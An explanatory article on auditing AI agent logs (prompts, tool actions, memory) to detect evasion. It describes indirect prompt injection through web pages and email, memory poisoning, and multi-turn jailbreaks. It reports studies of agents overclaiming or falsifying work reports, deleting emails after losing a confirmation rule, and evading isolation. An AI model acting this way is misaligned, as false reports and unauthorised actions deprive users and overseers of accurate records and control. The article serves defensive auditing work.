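# Auditing the prompt, action and memory logs of generative AI systems to detect evasion

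## What do the logs of a generative AI system record, and what counts as evasion?

A generative AI system uses a trained model to produce text, code, images or other content. Many of these systems can now also act, because developers give their language models tools to search the web, edit files, run commands and send email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing such actions and carrying them out with its tools. Logs are the records of this activity. Auditors examine them to establish what the system did, and whether a user, an outside attacker or the agent hid something from the people responsible for the system.

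Investigators rely on these records more than they would with ordinary software. As Robertson and Kosinski (2025) explain in *What is AI observability?*, an introduction from IBM, a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so running the system again may not reproduce an event. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued early for activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs, partly because they let investigators link an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices.

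### One task, followed through the logs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

Every agent's model runs inside a harness, the code that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and reads and writes any memory. Here the harness sends the model that sentence along with standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a note of the current folder. Each message carries a role, such as developer or user, which sets how much weight the model should give it. The role does not reliably show who wrote the message. Codex files its own note about the working folder under the user role, together with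 instructions that it has gathered from several saved sources, so an investigator cannot conclude that the person at the keyboard wrote an item marked "user". A prompt log, the record of everything that the harness puts before the model and of the model's replies, therefore has to include the source of each item.

The model can open a file only by replying with a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The action log records each request with its arguments, the permissions in force and the result. The cycle of request and result can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message telling the user what it did, here that it added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture. An auditor can confirm this only by checking the action log or the file itself.

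Before the tool call, the model also writes out some reasoning. Text of this kind that a log keeps is recorded reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought. Codex receives a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so someone who examines only the user's computer can read the summary but not the reasoning.

If the user then replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the harness sends the whole history again with the new message at the end. The prompt grows with each message, but every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can handle at once. Past a set threshold, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version that the model works from afterward. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the session, an append-only log of everything that happened,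 outside the context window, because messages removed by compaction are recoverable only if the system has stored them.

The diagram needs no memory beyond the conversation. But suppose the agent saves a note that this user likes bike sheds. For example, Anthropic's memory tool lets its Claude models write to files that they can read in later sessions. A memory log records what an agent stores, changes, recalls and deletes. Without one, an investigator may see an agent act on a preference but be unable to find the conversation it came from.

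*AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, sorts records into cognitive, operational and contextual ones, which cover an agent's reasoning, execution and environment. The division into prompts, actions and memory is probably handier for an investigator, since it follows content as it enters a system, affects what the system does and is stored.

### Logs, metrics, traces and audits

A log entry describes a single event at a known time. A metric is a number that engineers follow over time, such as response time or the count of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A trace is the ordered record of one run, from first input to last action, and each timed step in it is a span. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting such data, in which each model call and each tool call becomes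 a span, while token use and duration become metrics. For the README task, the metrics would give the seconds and tokens spent, the trace would give the order of the steps, and only the logged content would contain the text the model read before it acted.

Robertson and Kosinski's description of logs as "complete and immutable" is better read as an aim, because logs can be lost. An earlier version of Anthropic's service kept the session log in the same container (a self-contained computing environment) as the agent, so when the container failed, the log was lost too.

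Observability is a property of a system: the ability to work out what it did, and why, from the records it emits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists debugging, compliance auditing and post-incident analysis among the uses of these records. An audit is an activity that starts from a stated question and tests the records against it, though they may not hold the answer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The logging systems it compares commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep an agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Such a log could be excellent for finding out why a run was slow, yet contain nothing to show whether the agent had authority to delete a folder.

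Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) posed a well-defined question in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models file-review tasks and asked whether the agent had read every file and, if not, whether it disclosed the gap. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the output of the agent's tools, which a program can check from the transcript without judging motives. A second language model then compared the agent's report with this measurement. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The first figure is more reliable and, if anything, too low, because a single line was enough for a file to count as touched. The second is less reliable because it depends on a model's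 interpretation of the agent's report.

### The email agent

In March 2026 Microsoft's security team published *Observability for AI Systems*, which describes a scenario in which an email agent has a research agent look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page containing hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats the content as trusted input, follows the instructions and forwards confidential documents to people who should not have them. This is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the system reads and the model follows them.

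Every health metric stays normal throughout. Uptime is normal because both agents responded, latency because forwarding a document to a thief takes no longer than forwarding it to a colleague, and the error rate because the search, the handover and the email all succeeded. Conventional software follows paths that programmers laid down in advance, so its faults tend to surface as crashes, refusals or delays. An agent decides its next step as it runs, and it can carry out the wrong step without causing an error. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a companion guide, therefore describes uptime and error rates as poor indicators of quality and reliability in AI systems.

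Microsoft recommends that operators learn how often an agent normally calls tools and how much material it normally retrieves, and raise an alert when the agent departs from those levels. Such an alert might catch a bulk transfer of documents but would probably miss a single forwarded contract.

To find the cause, an investigator has to read the logged content and trace it across the two agents. The research agent's prompt log holds the web page. The email agent's prompt log holds the same text as a reply from the research agent, and its action log holds a call to the mail tool with the recipients' addresses. None of these entries looks wrong in isolation. The investigator needs to know that the order to forward the documents came from a web page, and can learn this from the logs only if the logs preserve provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of content and the path by which it reached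 the model. Microsoft asks developers to log where each part of the input came from and how far the system trusted it. Whatever schema the logs use, the label "web page" has to stay with the text when one agent passes it to another. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture the work of a single agent much more consistently than exchanges between agents, so the most important step in this scenario, the handover, is the one an investigator is least likely to find.

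### Three sources of evasion

Evasion is conduct that keeps the people watching a system from recording, noticing or correctly understanding an act. It can come from a user, an outsider or the agent, and the log looks different in each case.

A user evades by disguising a request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites evidence that some systems comply with malicious requests when they are encoded but refuse them in plain language. Microsoft points to Crescendo, a type of attack that spreads over many turns of conversation, each harmless on its own. The log may be complete in such cases, but a reviewer or an automated filter that looks at only one message misses its meaning or its place in the sequence. Microsoft's remedy is an identifier that stays the same throughout the conversation, so that a reviewer can put the turns back together.

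An outsider evades by planting instructions, as in the email scenario. A real example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that Ezell and colleagues use as a case study. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal private information without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. In such cases the log can wrongly implicate the user, because the agent acts in the user's name and with the user's permissions. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts of EchoLeak do not explain why the model complied. An explanation would require the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

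An agent evades by acting outside the channels that its operators record, or by misstating what it did. In the most prominent case, which Smyth and colleagues mention, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation coordinated with one another in the 2026 attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Misstatement is far more common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Agents also commonly leave information out of their reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked the same observer identical questions about the state of a task, once with the agent's reports to its user and once with the full execution record, and measured a gap of 40.7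 points in what the observer could recover.

Such reports cause harm later because people and other agents rely on them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent said it had deleted a secret when the underlying data was still recoverable, leaving a false record of the system's state that later decisions could rest on. Keeping a record that the agent does not write guards against this. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) put agents in workspaces where planted code could run without the agents intending it. The code ran in 62 trials, and the agents' final reports mentioned the problem in 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent monitoring had counted 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials.

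### Evasion and malfunction

A log alone is seldom enough to show that such a denial is a lie, because ordinary faults leave much the same traces. Unlike a malfunction, which hides things by accident, evasion hides them for a purpose, such as getting a forbidden answer or passing a check.

Gaps in the record are the simplest case. When Anthropic's engineers could see only the stream of events from a container, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a container that had gone offline all looked the same. An agent acting without being recorded might well have looked the same.

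Harmful actions can also have innocent causes. *StateWise* (2026) changed one record in an agent's memory and kept the task, the workspace and all other records the same. That single error substantially impaired the agent's work and induced unsafe actions. A deletion caused by a corrupted record appears in the action log as the same tool call as a deliberately harmful deletion, so an investigator needs the memory log to tell them apart.

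False reports also depend heavily on circumstances. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments when researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, though the true state of the task had not changed. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result does not show which change mattered. But a burst of false reports may reflect how someone arranged the work, and an auditor should rule that out before attributing the reports to a deceptive model.

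Some records give evidence of what an agent had noticed. In the trials with planted code, agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 runs, which makes it less likely that most final reports left out the risk because the agents had missed it. But a summary leaves many things out, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it produced its actions. They classify an agent's errors by its observable behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state.

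Researchers who study scheming care most about intent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system acts covertly if it hides its activities, aims or capabilities from human oversight, and its goals are misaligned if they differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. The paper identifies 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted on X. This count depends on what users chose to post, and it includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both. It therefore measures suspicious conduct, and the number of cases in which a system was really pursuing a hidden goal could be much smaller.

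Auditors can avoid most of this difficulty by describing what the system did. Another investigator can check a finding such as "The agent reported that the tests had passed, and the action log contains no test run." Yang and colleagues word their findings this way. They also separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond it, since an unsupported claim may still be true. In one part of their study, they collected 395 claims that agents had conceded were inaccurate or unsupported after a user objected. For 56 of these, the researchers could not establish from the surviving records what state the work had been in.

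## What must a log contain for a run to be reconstructed?

To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs a log that shows what was in the model's context at each step, what the model requested, what the harness then did, and on whose authority. Because a rerun may turn out differently, details that weren't logged often cannot be recovered.

Published advice on what to log varies a lot in detail. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a larger guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends monitoring agents to catch misuse and near misses but lists no fields. It refers readers to guidance recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, and to a list of commercial monitoring products. Microsoft's companion guide lists specific fields: the identity behind a request, the time, identifiers for the conversation and the run, user inputs and system responses,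 the source of retrieved material, and the name, arguments, permissions and output of each tool call.

The log should also record the trust level of each piece of input, which Microsoft asks for in its article on the email scenario, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each call. The companion guide's advice to capture policy decisions comes closest to covering approval.

| Field | Question that an investigator cannot answer without it |
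| --- | --- |
| Identity of the user; name and version of the agent | Whose request was this, and which version of the agent handled it? |
| Time | Did the agent read the web page before or after it sent the email? |
| Conversation and run identifiers | Which records belong to the same task, and what did the user ask for in earlier turns? |
| Assembled input | What text did the model have before it when it chose the action? |
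| Source of each part of the input | Did an instruction come from the user, the developer or a web page? |
| Trust level | Did the harness treat the text as an instruction or only as material to read? |
| Output | What did the model ask for, and what did it tell the user? |
| Tool name | Did the agent send a message or only draft one? |
| Arguments | Who received the message, and what was attached? |
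| Permissions | Did the agent have the authority to send it? |
| Approval | Did anyone, or any rule, check this particular message first? |
| Result | Did the tool report success? |

The user's message may be only a small part of the assembled input, as in the Codex example. If the log keeps only that message, it won't show the cause of an action that another part of the input prompted.

A log also needs separate fields for permissions and approval. The email agent had permission to send mail for its user, so the permissions field would look the same whether it sent a stolen contract or a lunch invitation. An approval field would show whether a person saw the recipient's address before the agent sent the message. If a system has long-term memory, the log must also record what it stored and recalled.

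### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A search written for one product's logs will fail on another's if every developer names these fields differently. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions therefore set common names and meanings. According to Greptime (2026), an observability vendor, the project formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered calls to language models and has since added agents, tool calls, content capture and quality evaluation.

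OpenTelemetry's conventions describe a run as a tree of spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one for each call to a model. Running a tool is a separate operation, `execute_tool`. Each span records the trace's identifier and its own, and every span except the first also records the identifier of its parent, the step it ran under. An investigator can follow these links from a tool call to the agent that made it, and then to the original request.

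The record of a model call has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered, so an investigator can see whether they differ. The recording software infers the provider's name and can get it wrong, because a service that imitates OpenAI's interface may be passing requests to another company's model. An investigator needs the conversation identifier to piece together an attack spread over many turns, but the field is required only when the software has the identifier available. An application that manages its own conversation history may have to add it.

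OpenTelemetry's conventions don't require logs to include the text of messages. Only the type of operation and the provider's name are compulsory for every model call. The messages sent to the model, its replies, the system instructions and the tool definitions are all opt-in, so software can follow the conventions fully and record none of them. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information, and it advises against capturing tool definitions by default because they can be large. Those concerns are reasonable, but with content capture off, the log of the email run would show a tree of agents and model calls, with times and token counts, and nothing from the web page. The model spans would also lack the arguments the model chose for its tool calls, because those are part of its reply.

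A log may not contain the full text even when capture is switched on, because the conventions allow software to filter or shorten messages. An investigator can sometimes detect this by comparing the logged messages with the input token count, which should cover the entire input, including any part the provider had cached. If a span records 40,000 input tokens and the logged messages amount to about 5,000, most of what the model read is missing from the log.

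The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the vendor TrueFoundry, writes that version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved the generative AI definitions to a separate repository in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at the old address, confirms this. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2026) showed no version tags for the new repository in late May, and Wang reports that it still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. An auditor can therefore cite a version number for logs that follow the older core conventions, but only a date or a particular state of the repository for logs that follow the newer ones.

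Old and new field names coexist. Software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier is supposed to keep its existing names unless an operator opts into the newer ones, so two applications in the same company may label the same event differently. A search for the new label returns no results and no error from the older application, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the application was inactive.

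Logs that use common names can also miss events because of where they are recorded. Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a service that sits between applications and model providers. Wang points out that a gateway can record only what passes through it, so the harness has to record local tool calls, retrieval and planning. Content can also be removed before a log is stored. For example, TrueFoundry's gateway has a setting that removes inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps the token counts, latency and model names.

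### AgentTrace's three surfaces

*AgentTrace* is a Python package designed to produce log records without rewriting the agent. It divides the records into operational, cognitive and contextual "surfaces". The package wraps the agent's public methods, the functions other code calls to use it. The wrapper writes one operational record when a method starts and another when it finishes or fails. Together, the two records give the method's name, its duration, and summaries of its arguments and result.

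Cognitive records hold prompts, replies and any reasoning the software can recognise in a reply, such as text the model placed between tags. For contextual records, *AgentTrace* modifies common software libraries as the agent runs so that they record web requests, database queries and cache operations. These records include details such as the address requested or the number of rows returned.

All three kinds of record have the same outer fields: a unique identifier, the surface, the agent's name, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. In the email scenario, the request for the web page would be recorded as contextual, the prompt containing the page's text as cognitive, and the call to the mail function as operational. If both agents pass the trace identifier along, an investigator can link all three records.

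AgentTrace's design can leave that investigator with an incomplete record. It saves operational and cognitive records to local files but sends contextual ones mainly to an OpenTelemetry system, with local copies optional. Someone who collects only the local files might find the planted instruction in a prompt but no record of the web request that brought it in. Summaries of arguments are also a problem if they omit the recipient's address. A logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible for reliability but means a run can finish normally with parts of its record missing. The paper reports no experiments, so AgentTrace's low overhead and value for security analysis are still design goals.

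### A sample record of the email run

The record below is invented and leaves out some routine steps. A user named Dana asks the email agent to find a supplier's opening hours and send them to a colleague. Every span also includes Dana's identity, the time, and the same conversation and run identifiers.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Content | Origin and trust level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
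| 1 | None | Invoke email agent | Find the supplier's opening hours and email them to Priya | Dana; trusted |
| 2 | 1 | Email agent calls its model | Output: ask the research agent for the hours | Request in span 1; trusted |
| 3 | 1 | Invoke research agent | Find the supplier's opening hours | Email agent; trusted |
| 4 | 3 | Research agent runs `fetch_page` | Argument: supplier.example/hours. Result: the hours, plus hidden text telling the reader to forward the contracts to an outside address | Web page; untrusted |
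| 5 | 3 | Research agent calls its model | Input: the page. Output: a reply containing the hours and the hidden text | Span 4; untrusted |
| 6 | 1 | Email agent calls its model | Input: the research agent's reply. Output: a call to `send_email` | Span 4, by way of span 5; untrusted |
| 7 | 1 | Email agent runs `send_email` | To: outsider@mail.example. Attachment: contracts.zip. Permission: send as Dana. Approval: none required. Result: sent | Recipient's address: span 4 |

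The origin field in span 6 exposes the planted instruction. Many logs would give the source of that input as "research agent", which is accurate but makes the text look like an internal message. Here the origin field leads the investigator back to span 4, which contains the hidden text and the page's address.

The parent-child links would not have shown where the text went, because they record only which step ran under which. The parent of span 6 is span 1, so the tree shows only that both agents were working on Dana's request. To trace the text, an investigator needs a separate field.

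The origin field in span 7 narrows the possible explanations further. In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a flat log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, without showing whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Here, a harness could fill in the origin field by searching the earlier spans for the address, which appears on the page but not in Dana's request. This method fails when a model paraphrases or summarises what it read. If the page had said "send this to the auditors" and the agent had looked up their address, a text search would have found no match.

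Even this record proves only that the email agent's model received the hidden text immediately before it generated the request to send the message, and that the address matches. It doesn't prove that the text caused the forwarding. To test that, an investigator would have to restore the input to span 6 and run the model with and without the hidden text, preferably several times each.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues make this distinction by how each link in a record was produced. The harness can log some links directly, such as which output a tool call produced. Others are inferred afterward, usually including any claim that one step would not have happened without another. The weakest links are those the agent itself declares. If the agent wrote "Dana asked me to forward the contracts" in its recorded reasoning, that would be evidence only that it wrote this, and the investigator would still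 have to check the claim against span 1.

They also separate influence from support. The hidden text influenced the email agent, if the replay confirms this, but it gave the agent no legitimate reason to send anything. A log that simply linked the web page to the email as its "source" would not distinguish the two.

### What current schemas leave out

Few existing schemas could hold even this short record in full. Wang, Zhang and colleagues find that schemas rarely represent all of the following: reasoning, retrieval, tool calls and their outputs, memory reads and writes, messages between agents, intermediate claims, final responses and changes to the outside world. Changes to the outside world are easy to overlook. Span 7 contains only the result the mail tool reported, "sent". An auditor would need the mail server's records to learn whether the contracts reached the outsider and whether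 anyone managed to recall them.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have similar gaps. Before the move to the new repository, they had no model-call fields for the origin or trust level of each message, or for permissions and approval. The example messages do have roles such as "user" and "tool", but a web page and a colleague's calendar would have the same role if both arrived through a tool. A developer would have had to add custom fields to record the last column of the sample record.

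For an agent that someone will later have to audit, Wang, Zhang and colleagues advise keeping one record per step instead of logging everything in finer detail. They would devote the remaining resources to making steps replayable and to a procedure by which human reviewers judge whether evidence supports a claim. They reason that even a token-by-token log of the email run would not show whether the agent would have sent the contracts without the hidden text.

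This seems right about causes, with two qualifications. The survey also says that tools with serious consequences may need each argument tracked separately, as with the recipient's address in span 7. The harness has to track these values while the agent is running, because an investigator may be unable to recover their path later. Replay also requires the original input, which is missing if the operator leaves content capture off.

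The survey is a more reliable guide to what well-known systems lack than to what every product lacks. The researchers found its 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent second reviewer checked their classifications. Much of the observability work it covers had not been peer reviewed.

### Measuring coverage

An organisation with many agents also needs to know how many of them keep usable records. Microsoft recommends tracking the share of all AI systems that send logs and traces to a monitoring system, and the share of abuse and security scenarios that the records cover. To measure the second, the organisation lists its most important scenarios, such as prompt injection or data theft, and checks whether it has the data to detect and respond to each.

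The two figures can differ widely. If a company runs 50 agents and 45 of them send logs and traces, its first figure is 90%. But if all 45 have content capture switched off, nobody could find a planted instruction in their records, so the company can't count that scenario as covered. The second figure is more informative for an investigator, but it takes more judgement to calculate.

Both figures depend on what the company counts. An agent that is unregistered and sends no records is left out of the calculation, which makes the first figure look better than it should. This is a realistic worry, since Microsoft lists "How many AI agents exist in my estate?" among the questions that companies want answered. The second figure rises if the company lists only scenarios that are easy to detect. Microsoft sets no target for either figure.

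Neither figure shows whether the record of a particular run is complete. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this property trace completeness and found no agreed way to measure it, because the missing part of a trace is unrecorded. They suggest testing a logging system against a reference harness that records everything, then calculating how much of the full trace the system captured. An operator could run a small version of this test by staging the email scenario with a harmless document, then asking a colleague who had no part in it to work out from the record where the recipient's address came from.

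## How can an agent's memory be audited?

In the email scenario, the email agent forwarded the contracts minutes after the research agent fetched the page, so a single trace covered the whole sequence. If the email agent had instead saved the hidden instruction and acted on it a week later in a new session, that session's trace would show the instruction coming from the agent's own memory, with no mention of a web page. To find the origin, an auditor has to follow content from one session to another, often through summaries and merged entries that have changed its wording.

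*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) identifies the places where an agent's state is stored, and proposes making its memory auditable by having the harness write a record each time content moves between them.

### Four stores and eight transfers

The working context contains the model's input at a given step: its instructions, recalled memories, summaries of earlier work and recent tool results. It also includes the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server does not have to process the same text again. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds entries that remain after a run ends. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as files, websites and mailboxes.

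An agent can alter its environment and its persistent memory, and undoing part of a run removes turns from the session history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the audit records and the list of active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot change. The harness, not the model, writes these records.

The table lists the eight transfers. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a piece of content, and it changes if the content changes.

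| Transfer | What happens | What the harness should record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Tool results, pages or files enter the working context | Source, trust and sensitivity of each piece; its fingerprint; the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and recalled memories into the prompt | Fingerprints of everything loaded; the decision to admit each memory |
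| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | Which user constraints and identifiers survived; where the full transcript is |
| Memory write | Content from a run enters persistent memory | Who or what wrote it; the pieces it came from and their labels; its authority; any verification |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites stored entries | The entries it used; the authority of the result; entries it replaced or revoked |
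| Action | A tool call changes the environment | Tool and arguments; origin of the inputs; the approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which versions of the environment, transcript, memory and server cache it restored; effects it could not undo |
| Delegation | One agent passes a task to another | The task, labels and permissions that went down; the result that came back |

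In the researchers' own software, seven of the eight record types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to produce, and the eighth, compaction, took a median of 81.6 microseconds. The average record was 524 bytes, so the records for a run with a thousand transfers would take up about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text, which the harness stores separately, and any check that requires another model call.

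### Recording changes to memory

If the email agent saves a note about a supplier, the record of the memory write should identify the exact turns the note came from. An auditor can then open the transcript and see whether Dana, a web page or the agent supplied the information. This works only if the transcript still exists, so Shah and Kathrotia want operators to keep any turn used to create a memory for as long as they keep the memory. A company that deletes transcripts after a month but never deletes memories would soon have memories whose source identifiers refer to deleted turns.

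The record should also include the result of any verification, but that result can't replace the source. Code that passes its tests may still contain a vulnerability, and a memory built from that code would carry the vulnerability into later work.

Consolidation complicates the audit trail because one new entry may draw on dozens of old ones. The new entry's record has to list them all, including those it made obsolete. Shah and Kathrotia cite *TEPA* (Zhou et al., 2026), which found that after earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memories only accumulated did worse than agents with no memory. An auditor who finds an agent acting on an outdated address needs to know whether the harness loaded the address after revoking it.

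That last point depends on the record of recall, which is part of context assembly. A copy of persistent memory shows what the agent could have read, but only the recall record shows which entries the harness gave the model at a given step and under what rule.

The harness should list the user's constraints and the important identifiers, such as file names and order numbers, before and after each compaction. A program can check that the identifiers match exactly. But a summary may paraphrase a constraint, so a model has to check whether it was kept, and untrusted text could mislead that model. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the constraints from the user's messages before any untrusted content arrives, and saving the checking model's prompt and answer for an auditor.

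If a summary's trust label is the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted, and after a few compactions the label no longer distinguishes trusted content from untrusted content. The harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately or by tracking the source of each claim.

### Signs of memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's memory to influence its later behaviour. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, showed that a web agent could store instructions from a manipulated page and later follow them on other sites. The attacker needed no direct access to the memory. The harness had written the entry in the ordinary way, so the memory store would have looked intact.

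An entry with no source is the easiest warning sign to search for. If the harness records every memory write, an entry without a record either reached the store by another route or had its record lost. The explanation may be innocent. For example, the entry may have been written before logging began, so an auditor should compare the two dates.

An entry that the agent wrote just after reading untrusted content is worth checking, but timing alone is weak evidence, because an agent that browses all day writes nearly all its memories shortly after reading something untrusted. The entry is more suspicious if it contains a detail found only in that content, such as an email address, or if it is an instruction rather than a statement of fact. Planted content can also stay in the working context for many turns before the agent saves it, so the identifiers of the source turns show where an entry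 came from more reliably than its timing does.

Auditors should be wary of text that describes its own origin. In a replay of existing agent traces, discussed by Shah and Kathrotia, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) found that planted text could defeat a check that trusted such descriptions. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

The hardest entry to catch is an instruction that has no effect until a later session. Every useful memory also affects later sessions. For example, the agent saves that Dana prefers short emails so that it can write short emails next week. A poisoned entry differs because it comes from an untrusted source and leads to a consequential action that the user did not request. An auditor can search for actions whose inputs include an entry from an earlier session, then trace the entry back to the turns it came from. This requires the logs from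 both sessions. Showing that the entry caused the action would still take a replay, as in the email run.

### Claims that gain authority

A memory entry can become dangerous even if no one planted it. If Dana says that she lives in Seattle, an agent may reasonably update her profile. If the agent reads this in a document, it should ask her first. But both cases can leave the same entry in memory, "The user lives in Seattle", and its wording doesn't show which one it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for consolidation that keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use.

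The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from customer-service transcripts. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. In one, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came only from a source that could not authorise the action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems, on seven models. A separate model judged whether the resulting memory entries implied more authority than their sources allowed.

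At least one claim gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, so the fault was widespread. On average, 17.8% of unauthorised claims gained authority, and the highest rate in any combination was 44.3%. The one combination with no failures had not stored any of the 350 claims.

Much of the apparent safety elsewhere also comes from forgetting. On average, the systems discarded 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, and about two thirds of those they kept had gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claims so that the systems would keep them, the rate of false authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim and any endorsement of it reduced the rate to 9.9%. Improving a memory system's recall may therefore increase false authority unless the system also preserves sources.

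The loss affects what agents do. Given the bare claim, models took the action about as often when they should not have (50.3% of cases) as when they should have (49.4%). Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A correct authority label in a separate field reduced it to 5.8%, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the action in 33.1% of cases.

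Zhan and colleagues also ran a complete system that assigned the labels automatically. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, with almost no change in how often the agent completed legitimate tasks. Shah and Kathrotia say that labels eliminate the problem, which is accurate for that system but too strong for the seven models in the controlled test.

The separate field also lets an auditor use a program to compare each entry's authority with the sources in its record and flag, for example, a "user decision" based entirely on the assistant's suggestion. This comparison cannot show whether an attacker exploited the error.

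### Constraints that disappear in compaction

Compaction can remove a rule that the user expected to last. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so.

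The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterward, a scripted user told it to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of them (about 37%). It also broke the rule in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. A missing constraint is good evidence of why an agent misbehaved, but many agents that lose a rule do no harm, and a few break a rule that the summary kept.

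Wang and colleagues then tested several compaction methods on longer chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the methods kept 17% of the user constraints that the researchers had inserted, but results varied widely. Keeping only the latest turns preserved almost none, as did using a program that deletes less important words, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Most of the conversations were about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint stated once, at the start. Shortening one set of conversations to 10,000 tokens raised retention to around 90%. An auditor should therefore measure retention in the product being audited instead of assuming that the 17% average applies.

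No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, so the earlier losses probably didn't happen only because the inserted constraints often had little to do with the conversation around them.

Most of the models in those tests were fairly small. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on coding tasks that run for hours in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). One task gave the agent three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

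Task scores barely reflected this. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test, scores stayed much the same whether compaction came early or late. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, whereas a rule the user gave in conversation may not exist anywhere else. An operator who checks only whether agents finish their work would have no reason to suspect a problem.

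The remedy that Wang and colleagues tested also gives auditors a baseline for checking summaries. A small model reads only the user's messages and keeps a running list of constraints, which the harness attaches to each summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints, and models then followed them in 93.4% to 96.3% of test questions. An auditor can compare such a list with each summary, find the first summary that lacks a given constraint, and examine the actions that followed.

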